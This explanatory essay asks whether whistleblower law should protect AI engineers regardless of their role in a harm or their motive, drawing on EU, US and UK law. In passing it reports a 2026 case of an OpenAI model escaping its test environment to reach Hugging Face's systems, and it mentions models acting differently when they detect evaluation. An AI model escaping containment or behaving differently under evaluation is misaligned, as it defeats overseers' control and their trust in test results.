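# Whether whistleblower protection for AI engineers should depend on their own role or motives

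## What is being asked, and what protection consists of

A whistleblower is a person who learns through work that an organisation is breaking the law or endangering people, and tells someone who can act on it, such as a manager, a regulator or sometimes the public. Many countries forbid employers from punishing whistleblowers. Some also keep the whistleblower's name secret, shield them from lawsuits, or pay for the information. Companies make similar promises in their own policies.

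An engineer who reports that an AI system is unsafe has usually worked on that system, and may also have a grievance against the employer, a rival job offer, or shares whose value depends on the outcome. AI engineers therefore often don't fit the popular image of a whistleblower as a bystander with nothing to gain. The question is whether any of this should change the protection they get. Anyone who writes a whistleblower statute or company policy answers it, even if only by leaving out role and motive.

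### Four engineers and one report

In a hypothetical case, a company tests AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own over long periods, on sealed-off machines with network filters meant to stop the agents from reaching anything outside. An engineer who worked on this containment discovers that it does not work and reports it. The case has four versions, each with a different engineer but the same report and evidence.

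- Engineer A did ordinary work on the containment.
- Engineer B signed off an incomplete test of it, on a manager's instruction.
- Engineer C falsified test results. Nobody had asked C to.
- Engineer D did ordinary work, like A, but reports just after a bad performance review and with a competitor's offer in hand.

Engineers A, B and C differ in what they did, while A and D did the same work and differ only in why they might be speaking up. The clearest argument for ignoring both role and motive is that the hole in the containment is equally dangerous whoever reports it. People hesitate to accept that argument because of Engineer C.

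### The parts of a whistleblower rule

Drafters of a whistleblower rule must decide whom it covers, what those people may report and to whom, how firmly they must believe it, how they prove retaliation, and what they get if they succeed. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) addresses all of these in one text. It sets minimum standards, which member states had to write into national law by December 2021.

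It covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also covers former workers and applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. The protective measures extend to colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report. The definition of a work-related context includes work activities "irrespective of the nature of those activities", so on its wording an engineer who learned of a fault by helping to create it is covered just as much as a colleague who noticed it.

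The range of subjects people may report on is narrower. The directive protects reports of breaches of Union law in listed fields, including product safety and network security, and of conduct that defeats the purpose of those laws. It also covers breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to. In the United States, what people may report depends on the sector, because Congress has passed separate statutes for railways, nuclear plants, securities and other sectors.

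Protection also depends on who receives the report. Under the directive, a worker may report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. Whoever receives the report must acknowledge it within seven days and normally respond within three months. The directive protects workers who tell the public only if an authority has had the report and nobody took appropriate action in time, if the worker reasonably sees an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if going to the authority would risk retaliation or have little chance of working. American securities law is stricter about the order of events. Rule 21F-2 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reproduced by FindLaw, requires a written submission to the Commission before the retaliation occurs, so an employee who is fired after telling only a manager cannot claim under that rule.

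The directive requires reasonable grounds to think the information true at the time of reporting. American law mostly uses a similar standard of reasonable belief, which requires that the reporter believed the report and that a person with the same knowledge and training could have believed it too. A mistaken reporter can still qualify for protection. Knowingly reporting something false disqualifies the reporter, and the directive requires member states to penalise it. Engineer C meets the belief test more easily than anyone, because C knows exactly which results are false.

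Proof of retaliation has its own structure. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency, investigates complaints under 25 statutes, and OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) gives four elements common to them all:

1. Protected activity: the employee did something the statute protects, such as reporting a hazard.
2. Employer knowledge: someone involved in the decision knew or suspected as much.
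3. Adverse action: the employer did something that would discourage a reasonable employee from reporting, which can be a reassignment as well as a dismissal.
4. Nexus: the report and the adverse action are connected.

The second element can be met even if nobody told the employer who complained. OSHA's manual for investigators gives the example of a complaint about the only lathe in a plant, which only one person operates.

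Nexus is usually harder to prove, since few managers write in a termination letter that they are firing someone for complaining. Investigators therefore look at timing, hostility toward the report, how the employer treated comparable staff, and whether its explanation keeps changing. Statutes differ on how strong the connection must be. Some require the employee to show that the dismissal would not have happened without the report, while others require only that the report was a contributing factor, meaning that it played any part. Under the directive, once the worker shows a report and a detriment, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". Role and motive can affect a case at this stage even under a rule that never mentions them, because C's falsified results or D's bad review give the employer a ready explanation.

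The last part of protection is the remedy. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), workers have obtained their jobs back, lost pay, legal fees and compensation for other harm after OSHA findings. The directive provides for full compensation and for interim relief while a case is running. It also bars employers from using contracts to remove any of these protections, which matters a good deal in an industry that pays its staff partly in shares.

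### Four things called protection

People use the word "protection" for at least four different benefits, and much of the disagreement about role and motive comes from treating those benefits as one.

Job protection, or anti-retaliation protection, forbids an employer to punish someone for making a report and provides a remedy if the employer does so. It aims to leave the person roughly where they would have been had they not reported. It does not protect them from dismissal for other reasons. Under the directive's test, a company could still dismiss Engineer C for falsifying results if it proved that the falsification was the real reason.

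Immunity is freedom from liability, which could cover the act of reporting or the reporter's part in the wrong itself. Under the European Union's directive, a reporter who reasonably thought the disclosure necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, disclosing a trade secret or defaming the company. Ordinary law still governs liability for acts that are unrelated to the report or not necessary for revealing the breach, including the reporter's part in the wrong. So C could hand over the real test data without fear of a trade-secret suit and still face any liability for having faked the published figures.

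Confidentiality keeps the reporter's identity from everyone except the staff who handle the report, with exceptions for investigations and court proceedings. It has to start when the report arrives, before anyone has established what the reporter did. A condition about the reporter's conduct is therefore awkward to apply, because someone in C's position could not know in advance whether their identity would stay secret and would have strong reason to stay quiet. Confidentiality also protects reporters less on a small team, because if three people maintained the containment, a manager has only three names to guess from.

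A reward is money for useful information. The directive's articles provide none, while the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people by mid-2025, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). The case for looking at the reporter's conduct is strongest for rewards, because a person who creates a fault and is then paid for reporting it profits from the fault, whereas a worker who merely keeps a job does not.

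The SEC's Rule 21F-2 sets separate conditions for awards, confidentiality and protection from retaliation. Under that rule, a person can qualify for protection from retaliation without meeting the conditions for an award. The rule titles listed in the University of Cincinnati College of Law's *Securities Whistleblower Incentives and Protections (Rules 21F-1 to 21F-18)* include one on awards to people "who engage in culpable conduct". A drafter can therefore deny C a payment without changing the protection from dismissal that C and others have.

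### Why the question is acute in AI

Bullock and Arnold observe that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones able to identify its risks. For example, the person who configured a filter can see that it fails when an agent phrases a request a certain way, but an outsider cannot. A clean-hands rule withholds or reduces protection because the reporter took part in what is reported. In this field, such a rule would affect the best-informed witnesses first.

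It would also affect many people. Different groups prepare a model's training data, run the training, write the tests, build the containment and decide on release. Each contributes something to whatever goes wrong, and the contribution is usually of the same kind as Engineer A's. If "took part" means "contributed", hardly anyone who understands the system would be left to report on it. A workable rule would have to distinguish A from C and specify how to treat B.

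The other difficulty is that much of what these engineers fear breaks no law. In an example from Bullock and Arnold, a company's own evaluation finds that its new model can, with some coaxing, plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misstates the test results in public and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal, and equally unclear what the legal position would be of an employee who quietly told a government agency.

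In a real case in 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of the environment where the company was testing its hacking skills and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who had foreseen the escape and warned a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether American law would have protected that person, because federal law protects government employees who warn of a "substantial and specific danger", while the protections for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would extend protection to warnings of such danger at AI companies. It was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech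 Industry Insiders* (2026).

This gap complicates the question of role as well as what people may report. In securities law, a "culpable" whistleblower is someone who took part in a violation, so the definition doesn't apply where there was no violation. Engineer B's incomplete test may have broken a company procedure but no statute. If a rule still excludes people who were "at fault", who counts as at fault will tend to depend on the employer's own procedures.

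AI employees made the point about legality themselves in 2024. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an exit agreement whose terms became public that May. A journalist who had seen the agreement reported that it barred former employees from criticising the company for life, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned, according to the journalist's account, which the software developer Simon Willison reposted.

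Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused. According to the post *openai exodus*, he had resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, and the equity he put at risk made up 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* values it at nearly $2 million. OpenAI apologised after the press coverage and promised not to enforce the provisions. Kokotajlo had helped build the technology he wanted to warn about, and the large sum he had at stake was, in his case, a reason to keep quiet. A ban on dismissal alone would not have helped him because he had already left; he needed immunity from a contract and security for what he had earned.

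In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. They called on AI companies to accept four principles:

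- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through vested pay;
- an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- a culture in which staff may raise such concerns openly, so long as trade secrets stay protected;
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories accepted limits on which channel a person should try first and what they may reveal, but proposed no limits based on what the person had built or why they were speaking.

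### Three meanings of "role"

"Role", like "protection", needs a careful definition because it has more than one sense. The first is taking part in the harm, which is how A, B and C differ and what clean-hands rules concern.

"Role" can also mean the post a person holds. Legislators exclude some people from protection because of their job, whatever their conduct. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and not all of them. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* notes that political appointees and people with significant policy-making duties are not protected. The Act does not protect an engineer at a private AI company, even one who took no part in any wrongdoing.

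Finally, a person may report as part of the job. If Engineer A's job is to test the containment and write up what fails, the report is duty speech, a warning made in the ordinary course of employment. The employer can then present a dismissal as a judgment on how A did the job. Tomek Korbak was one of three safety researchers whose dismissal by OpenAI became public in October 2026. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job", referring to an outside evaluator (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI says the three broke its policies on sensitive information (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

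Several senses of "role" can apply to one person. Suppose Engineer B is a contractor whose job is testing the containment. B signed off on the incomplete test, may hold a post the statute doesn't cover, and made the report in the course of ordinary duties. Deleting the clean-hands rule would remove only the first obstacle, and B could still lose the case on either of the others.

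## Choosing what the reporter must believe, and whether motive counts

After deciding which posts and channels a rule covers, the drafter must still decide what state of mind to require of the reporter. Nearly every whistleblower law requires some belief about the facts. Some laws have also required a proper reason for speaking, which has caused far more trouble. British and American courts both applied a motive test, and both legislatures later removed it as a bar to protection.

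### The two halves of reasonable belief

Reasonable belief has a subjective half, the reporter's own belief, and an objective half, what a similarly placed person could have believed.

*Government Organization and Employees*, the title of the U.S. Code that governs federal workers, defines the objective half using an imaginary "disinterested observer" who knows the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily have found out. The employee's belief is reasonable if this observer could reasonably conclude that those facts are evidence of, for example, a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

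Suppose an engineer finds a log showing that an AI agent's request reached an outside address, and reports that containment has failed. The address later turns out to belong to a simulated network that the test team had built. The engineer was wrong, but keeps protection if the log looked just as it would after a real escape. The engineer has a weaker case if a label one click away identified the address as simulated, because the engineer could easily have checked.

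The two halves exclude different people. An engineer who reports that the filter fails, knowing that it works, does not hold the belief. An engineer who sincerely thinks an agent has escaped, based on a colleague's joke, holds a belief that the observer could not share.

Under the European Union's directive, the reporter must have reasonable grounds to believe both that the information is true and that it falls within the directive's scope. An engineer who reasonably but wrongly thinks a containment failure breaches network-security law therefore does not lose protection because of that mistake. According to the preamble, people who raise reasonable suspicions without positive proof deserve protection, but those who pass on unsubstantiated rumours or information that is already fully public do not.

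A statute, including one on AI, can also set a higher standard of belief for reports to a wider audience, as the UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 did. Under the Act, a worker had to reasonably believe that the information tended to show a wrong, such as a danger to health or safety. A worker who went to an outsider, such as a journalist, also had to reasonably believe that the allegations were substantially true.

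The test does not depend on why the reporter spoke, but its objective half already guards against one harm a bad motive can cause, a distorted reading of the evidence. If Engineer D resents the company and mistakes ordinary noise in the logs for an escape, D fails the test because a disinterested observer would not agree. If the observer would agree, D's resentment has not distorted the part of the report that matters.

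### How "good faith" brings motive back in

Motive often becomes part of a rule through the phrase "good faith", which can mean either honest belief in the report or a proper motive for making it. A person can have one without the other. For example, Engineer D may be certain that the containment has failed and also want to embarrass the manager who wrote the bad review.

Drafters tend to use "good faith" without choosing between these meanings. *Overview of whistleblower protection* quotes article 33 of the United Nations Convention against Corruption, which requires states to consider protecting anyone who reports "in good faith and on reasonable grounds". Readers can take "good faith" as the subjective half of reasonable belief and "reasonable grounds" as the objective half. But if a law requires both good faith and an actual, reasonable belief, the belief requirement already covers honesty.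 Courts dislike treating words in a statute as redundant, so they look for another meaning for "good faith", and motive is the obvious candidate.

Good faith can mean different things in two claims about the same allegation. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Mr R A Saad v Southampton University Hospitals NHS Trust*, a British hospital employee had brought both a whistleblowing claim and a discrimination claim. The lower tribunal had applied its approach to good faith in the whistleblowing claim to the discrimination claim as well. The appeal judge held that this was a mistake, because bad faith in the discrimination statute had a core meaning of dishonesty and motive was at most part of the background. The judgment, published by the legal archive BAILII, treated the employee's actual belief in his allegation as enough to answer the charge of bad faith.

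Company policies can contain the same ambiguity. If a company promises to protect staff who raise concerns "in good faith", D may think this covers anyone who is honest, while the manager who receives D's report may think it covers only people without grudges.

### The British motive test and its removal

The 1998 Act, as quoted in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Street v. Derbyshire Unemployed Workers Centre* (2003), set several conditions for a disclosure to an outsider. The worker had to act in good faith, reasonably believe the allegations substantially true, and not act for personal gain. The disclosure also had to be reasonable in all the circumstances, and the worker needed a reason for going outside, such as an earlier report to the employer.

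Mrs Street was an administrator at a non-profit centre that advised unemployed and low-paid people. She wrote to the treasurer of a council that funded the centre and made three allegations against its manager, Colin Hampton. They concerned a secret account, foreign trips, and work she said he made her do for other organisations in the centre's time. She showed some of this material to a councillor too. An investigator from outside the management committee cleared Hampton and called the allegations mischief-making. The centre then dismissed her for gross misconduct.

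The employment tribunal found that she met every condition of the Act except good faith. It concluded that she had acted out of personal antagonism towards Hampton because of how she believed he had treated a family friend and the councillor. It also held against her that she had not cooperated with the treasurer or the centre after making the allegations. Her lawyer argued on appeal that "in good faith" simply meant with an honest intention, and that what she did later could not undo it. The centre's lawyer replied that Parliament had not meant to protect disclosures made out of a grudge.

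The centre won *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers’ Centre* (2004) in the Court of Appeal. Lords Justices Auld, Wall and Jacob held that good faith meant honesty and, depending on the context, something more, since honesty could already be part of the Act's other conditions. They accepted that people have mixed motives, and told tribunals to find a lack of good faith only where the predominant motive was ulterior. According to Personnel Today's *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers Centre*, they also endorsed the lower court's remark that the Act was not there to "allow grudges to be promoted".

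The ruling was narrower than it could sound, because a worker with no dominant motive, good or bad, keeps protection under the court's formula. Yet Thompsons' *Blowing the whistle*, a law firm's note, summarised the case as protecting whistleblowers only if their main aim is to right a wrong. A worker who read that summary and was unsure of their main aim would have had reason to stay silent, even though the court's test might have protected them.

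Later tribunals did not always weigh motives against each other either. In *Meares v Medway Primary Care Trust*, an employee had written an angry letter that complained, among many other things, that staff had been bullied and harassed. The lower tribunal refused protection because she had written it to undermine her line manager. She appealed, arguing that the tribunal should have compared the strength of her different motives. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the lower tribunal only had to decide whether she had acted in good faith, as *Street* had defined it. Colleagues who had been bullied had the same interest in the letter whatever she felt about the manager.

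The Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 removed good faith as a condition of protection. It instead let tribunals cut compensation by up to 25% when a worker had not made the disclosure in good faith. The law firm Willans describes a later case, *Kay*, in which a tribunal was found on appeal to have made an error of law by confusing the worker's motive with the worker's belief. The tribunal should have considered whether the worker reasonably believed that the disclosure tended to show wrongdoing and was in the public interest.

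That public-interest requirement also dates from 2013. Mayhew and Tutin (2017), in *Long Awaited Court of Appeal decision considers ‘public interest’ test in whistleblowing*, explain that Parliament added it to reverse a 2002 ruling, *Parkins v Sodexho*, which had let an employee rely on a breach of his own employment contract. The requirement excludes private complaints on the basis of their subject matter. The Court of Appeal held in 2017 that belief in the public interest need not be the worker's main motive. British law still excludes reports made to outsiders for personal gain, so it treats that motive differently from spite.

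### The American test that was not in the statute

The American experience suggests that leaving the words "good faith" out of a law is not enough to keep motive out. The federal law of 1978 protected an employee's disclosure of information that the employee "reasonably believes" is evidence of wrongdoing. It did not mention motive, but a court added a motive test.

The case was the Federal Circuit's *Fiorillo v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1986). Francis Fiorillo, a guard at the federal prison at Terminal Island, California, had complained for years about misconduct there. Only some of his complaints had proved well founded. In April 1983 he sued the Bureau of Prisons and spoke to reporters. The newspapers printed his allegations that a convicted spy had almost unlimited access to telephones and that staff had sexually abused female inmates. They also printed his view that he would never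 be promoted because of what he had reported.

The Bureau suspended and demoted him. An arbitrator rejected its charges that he had misused sick leave and was unwilling to work, leaving only the charge over his statements to the press. Neither side disputed that those statements caused the demotion, so the main question was whether the law protected them.

Two of the three judges held that it did not. The majority wrote that a whistleblower's "primary motivation" must be the desire to inform the public, not personal vindictiveness. It accepted the arbitrator's finding that Fiorillo had spoken for personal reasons and added that his news was stale. Judge Davis, concurring, thought the private grievance so dominated the public matters that they could not stand alone.

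Judge Newman dissented. She argued that the majority had misread the Supreme Court's free-speech cases, which depend on the content and context of what an employee says. She also argued that the arbitrator had misread a regulation that excluded complaints affecting only the complainant's own personnel situation from the whistleblower category. In her view, the arbitrator had treated a rule about subject matter as a rule about motive. At the time, prosecutors had already indicted three officials from the same prison for corruption, although the prosecutor in charge said that Fiorillo's charges were not relevant to her investigation.

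Newman also predicted that the decision would deter any employee who could be shown to have a personal motive. That was an overstatement, because the test concerned *primary* motivation. But the test does create a practical difficulty, since a guard deciding whether to speak can judge the evidence he has but cannot know how a court will later rank his reasons.

Congress took a long time to remove the test completely. In 1989 it changed the protected category from "a disclosure" to "any disclosure". A Senate bill printed in the Congressional Record's *Federal Employee Protection of Disclosures Act* in 2003 would have protected disclosures "without restriction to" motive, among other things. Congress did not add the present clause until 2012. Under that clause, a disclosure does not lose protection because of "the employee's or applicant's motive for making the disclosure". Other clauses in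 the same list cover the time since the events and whether someone had disclosed the information before. Together they deal with the majority's complaint that Fiorillo's news was stale.

The old approach persisted even after the amendment. Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblowers with axes to grind are protected* describes a case about a report that a police officer was asleep on the job. The administrative judge relied on a 1996 decision that predated the new clause. The Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints, had to argue that the plain words of the amended statute settled the matter.

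### Europe's split

Article 6 of the European Union's whistleblower directive lists what a reporter must show to be protected, and it includes no motive condition. The omission is deliberate. According to recital 32, in the explanatory preamble, the reporter's motives "should be irrelevant in deciding whether they should receive protection". A recital is not a binding rule, but it guides courts in interpreting the articles. Member states may give reporters more protection than the directive requires, but not less, so a national law that added a motive condition would probably fall below the minimum.

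The preamble also separates motive from subject matter. Recital 22 lets member states use other procedures for complaints about interpersonal conflicts that affect only the reporter. If D wrote only to contest the performance review, a grievance process could take the complaint, but D's anger about the review would not turn a report about the hole in the containment into a grievance.

Ireland had put the rule in an operative provision five years earlier. Section 5(7) of its Protected Disclosures Act 2014 makes the motivation for a disclosure irrelevant to whether it is protected. As passed, the Act still let motive affect compensation, which could be reduced by up to 25% if getting the wrongdoing investigated was not the worker's sole or main motivation. This is close to the British rule on compensation.

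The European Court of Human Rights still uses a good-faith criterion that includes motive. The court decides whether a state has violated the right to free expression, for instance by letting an employer dismiss someone for a leak. It set out six criteria, including good faith, in *Guja v Moldova* (2008), a case about a press officer who gave a newspaper letters showing political pressure on prosecutors. Under the good-faith criterion, a disclosure driven by personal grievance or the hope of gain gets weaker protection. The court kept all six criteria in *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023), where an employee of the accounting firm PwC had passed clients' tax documents to a journalist. Halet won, but the good-faith criterion did not decide his case because the national courts had accepted that he acted in good faith.

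The Strasbourg court weighs good faith alongside the public interest in the information, the harm to the employer and other matters, whereas under the old British rule the absence of good faith was enough by itself to defeat Mrs Street's claim. The European Union states in the directive's preamble that the directive draws on the Strasbourg cases, but it departs from them on motive. A drafter can write an ordinary employment statute that protects more people than the human-rights minimum does, and including a motive test does not by itself make a statute contrary to human-rights law.

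### The case for a motive test

*Emerging criminal and human rights issues related to whistleblowing* says that a frequent question in this field is whether the word "whistleblower" should cover only people who act from conscience or also people who report for financial gain. There are reasons for the narrower view besides disdain for financial motives.

One concern is that a malicious reporter has a reason to do as much harm as possible to the person accused. An accusation hurts that person even when an investigation clears them, as it cleared Hampton. D could wait to report a known problem until the week of a product launch, accuse the manager instead of describing the fault, and go to the press when an email would have got the problem fixed.

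Extortion is a more serious version. An engineer might threaten to tell the regulator about the containment unless the company promotes them. If the company refuses, the engineer reports and claims protection, so the rule seems to have strengthened the threat.

Rival AI companies also have an interest in these reports, because a report that delays one company's release helps its competitors. Few companies train the most capable models, and they hire from one another. D, who has an offer from a competitor, could gain from such a delay. A competitor could even encourage the report.

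The deepest argument for considering motive is about loyalty. Employees owe their employer a duty of confidence, and whistleblower law makes an exception for the public's benefit. On this view, the exception isn't meant for someone who uses it to pursue a private grudge. In *Street*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal cited a precedent for this reasoning, a 1972 dispute over a work-to-rule in which Lord Denning held that an otherwise lawful act can become unlawful because of "the motive or object with which it is done".

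### Why these arguments do not justify a bar

Each of these worries concerns something real, but in most of them the harmful thing is an act that a rule can address directly.

Extortion is the clearest case. When it succeeds, the company pays and the engineer stays silent, so there is no report for a motive test to exclude. The test applies only after the extortion has failed and the public has received the warning. The company can still discipline the engineer for the demand, and courts can punish it as a crime, while the report stays protected.

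The same approach works for reports that could help a competitor. Under the European Union's directive, an authority that receives trade secrets in a report may use or disclose them only as far as proper follow-up requires. Sending the containment design to a competitor would not satisfy the channel rules or the directive's condition for immunity, because nobody could reasonably think it necessary for revealing a breach. If D only tells a regulator that the filter fails, the competitor may benefit, but so does everyone the agents could have harmed.

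Lord Denning's example does not apply well to a true warning. The employees who worked to rule meant to disrupt their employer's business, and their acts disrupted it. An engineer who accurately reports a hole in the containment informs others of it, even if the engineer mainly hoped to embarrass a manager. The warning is as useful as one from a colleague with no grudge, and the people it protects had no part in the quarrel.

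Malice is harder to answer fully, because motive can affect when and how a person reports. A company can make prompt reporting of known containment failures an ordinary duty for all engineers, including those who delay out of timidity. It can also require them to use the right channel. A tribunal can apply these rules without deciding what D felt. The rules won't catch everyone who times a report out of spite, but accepting that seems better than losing the warnings that a motive test would deter.

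Motives are also hard to separate, because reporting problems for years and being ignored tends to produce resentment, and so does retaliation. Fiorillo's stated grievance was that he could not get promoted because of what he had reported. If he was right about the cause, the court held against him a resentment that the prison had created. A motive test can therefore benefit an employer who treats someone badly after a first, internal warning, because any later report to a regulator will look like revenge. D's poor review might have followed an earlier complaint about the containment.

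A tribunal looking for the dominant motive has to investigate the reporter. In *Street*, the tribunal looked at friendships, a dispute involving other people, and what the reporter did after reporting. An AI engineer could expect similar questions about private messages, job applications and shareholdings. The hearing then spends less time on the employer's motive for the dismissal, which is the motive an anti-retaliation rule is meant to address.

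Motive can still matter as evidence, because some AI safety claims are difficult to check. An outsider can rerun a containment test fairly quickly, but may struggle to confirm that a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being evaluated. When the reporter's account is most of what an investigator has, a rival offer or a grudge is a legitimate reason to look for corroboration. That affects how much weight the investigator gives D's claim, but it doesn't give the company a right to fire D for making it.

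### Penalising the lie

A rule without a motive test needs another way to deal with deliberate falsehood. Article 23 of the directive does this by penalising knowingly false reports and requiring compensation for the damage. The penalty applies only if someone establishes that the reporter knew the information was false. An error is not enough, even if the reporter was careless and enjoyed making the accusation.

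This produces three levels of outcome for a report that turns out to be wrong:

- An honest reporter with reasonable grounds keeps full protection.
- An honest reporter without reasonable grounds loses protection, but does not face the penalty for a knowing falsehood.
- A reporter who knew the report was false loses protection, faces the penalty, and may have to compensate the person accused.

Older British discrimination statutes, by contrast, withdrew protection only when an allegation was both false and not made in good faith, as Judge McMullen noted in the tribunal's 2003 *Street* judgment. Someone who told the truth out of spite kept protection, and so did someone who was honestly wrong. This rule comes close to a penalty for lying if "good faith" means honesty, but it protects fewer mistaken people if a court decides that good faith also requires a proper motive.

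Penalties can also frighten honest people, who may worry that an employer will call their mistake a lie. Experiments can measure how often reporters lie when protection is generous. Whatever they find, requiring proof that a reporter knew the claim was false protects people like Engineer A, who misread a log, from most of the risk.

### Three designs applied to Engineer D

Suppose D's evidence is sound, D honestly believes it, and the company dismisses D because of the report. A tribunal finds that D's main motive for reporting was resentment over the performance review. It would normally award $400,000, a sum invented for this comparison.

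| Design | What motive decides | Result for D |
|---|---|---|
| Bar, as in Britain after *Street* | Whether D has any whistleblower protection | Nothing under the whistleblower rule |
| Reduced remedy, as in Britain since 2013 | How much of the award D keeps | Between $300,000 and $400,000 |
| Irrelevance, as in US federal employment since 2012 | Nothing at the stage of deciding whether the report qualifies | $400,000 |

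The bar has the oddest consequence, because the company could admit that it fired D for an accurate safety warning and still defeat the whistleblower claim. This is close to what happened to Fiorillo, since everyone accepted that his statements had caused his demotion. Depending on the country, D might have another claim for unfair dismissal, but may not have brought it in time. Mrs Street's lawyers tried to add one during her hearing, but the tribunal refused because the deadline had passed.

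A reduced remedy avoids that result. A drafter who needs employers' support might accept it, since it takes account of the objection about malice and keeps most of the protection. But it also keeps much of what was wrong with the bar. The company still has a reason to search for evidence of D's resentment, D still has to answer questions about it, and the company can use the possible cut to bargain before the hearing. Willans calls the British reduction a substantial financial deterrent. In a field where employees hold valuable shares, a quarter of an award could be a very large sum.

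Treating motive as irrelevant is the best of the three options for job protection. D's review and job offer may still come up when the company argues that it dismissed D for some other reason, but they no longer determine whether the report is protected. The rule should state explicitly that motive is irrelevant, because the American court read a motive test into a statute that had none. It should also leave out the words "good faith", or define them as honest belief in the report.

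## Choosing whether the reporter's own part in the harm counts

Making motive irrelevant settles Engineer D's case but not that of Engineer C, who falsified the containment results before reporting that the containment had failed. Some legislators protect people like C as they would any other reporter, while others withdraw protection once the reporter's part in the wrong passes a certain point.

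### The rules on offer

The most generous rule protects reporters even if they took part in the harm. The European Union's directive follows this rule, so it protects C from retaliation for the report but not from dismissal for the falsification.

The U.S. Code's *Employee protection* section bans retaliation against nuclear workers, but the ban does not apply to an employee who, "acting without direction from his or her employer", deliberately causes a violation of nuclear law. Congress added this deliberate-violation exclusion in 1978, and the Clean Air Act and the federal water-pollution statute contain nearly identical ones. An employer has to prove that the employee caused the violation deliberately and without the employer's direction.

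Aviation law has the same exclusion. Until 2020 it applied only to employees of airlines and their contractors. Congress then extended both the protection and the exclusion to employees of aircraft manufacturers. Engineers at these manufacturers are probably the closest existing parallel to the staff of an AI developer, because they design a complicated product whose faults may appear long after they finish their part of it.

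The planner-and-initiator rule is narrower. It appears in the U.S. Congress' *Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2019* (2020), which became law in December 2020 and protects people who report crimes such as price-fixing. According to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2020 (CAARA)* (2025), a person loses protection only if they "planned and initiated" the violation, a related crime, or an obstruction of the Justice Department's investigation. Read literally, the rule still protects someone who willingly carried out another person's plan.

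Congress drew the line there because of how price-fixing works. It requires an agreement between competitors, and OSHA tells its investigators that the crime is complete once the competitors agree, even if nobody carries out the agreement. Nearly everyone who can describe such an agreement from the inside has therefore taken part in it. Some reward schemes use a similar line to reduce payments to people who planned the wrongdoing.

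The strictest option is a general defence of unclean hands, which lets the employer argue that the reporter's own misconduct should bar them from any remedy. An employer can try to raise this defence even under a statute that has no exclusion, because it comes from the general law.

### Where unclean hands comes from, and why courts limit it

The English Court of Chancery developed equity, a body of law that supplied remedies the ordinary courts did not give, such as orders to do or stop doing something. These remedies were discretionary, so the court could refuse them to a claimant who had behaved badly, hence the maxim that whoever comes to equity must come with clean hands. The misconduct had to be closely connected to the claim, so general bad character was not enough. A related doctrine, *in pari delicto* ("in equal fault"), stops one wrongdoer from suing another over a wrong they share.

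An order that gives an employee their job back looks a lot like an equitable remedy, so the defence has some appeal in employment cases. It also fits C's facts, because C's falsification and C's report concerned the same containment. The company would say that a court should not help someone who deceived the company about that containment.

American courts limit the defence when a statute lets private people sue partly for the public's benefit. In the leading case, *Perma Life Mufflers v. International Parts Corp.* (1968), dealers who ran Midas muffler shops sued the franchisor over terms that restricted where they could buy and sell and what they could charge. The lower courts threw out their antitrust claims because the dealers had signed those terms and made money under them. The Supreme Court reinstated the claims, reasoning that such lawsuits deter companies from breaking antitrust law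 and that the public would lose this deterrent if the people best placed to sue could not. It left open whether a plaintiff who had been a full and equal partner in the scheme might still lose.

The Supreme Court applied the same thinking to employment in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* in 1995. Christine McKennon, a secretary at the newspaper for about thirty years, lost her job and sued for age discrimination. During the lawsuit she admitted copying confidential financial documents while she worked there. The newspaper said it would have fired her immediately had it known, and the lower courts held that this ended her case.

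The Supreme Court disagreed unanimously. The newspaper didn't know about the copying when it dismissed her, so the copying could not have been its reason. But the copying could still limit her remedy. Under what lawyers call the after-acquired evidence rule, if an employer proves that it would have dismissed the employee for the newly discovered misconduct alone, the employee normally does not get the job back, and compensation for lost pay stops on the day the employer found out.

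Suppose C earns $240,000 a year. The company fires C on 1 March because of the report, then discovers on 1 September that C falsified the results. C would receive about $120,000 in lost pay for the retaliation, but the company would not have to rehire someone who faked safety data.

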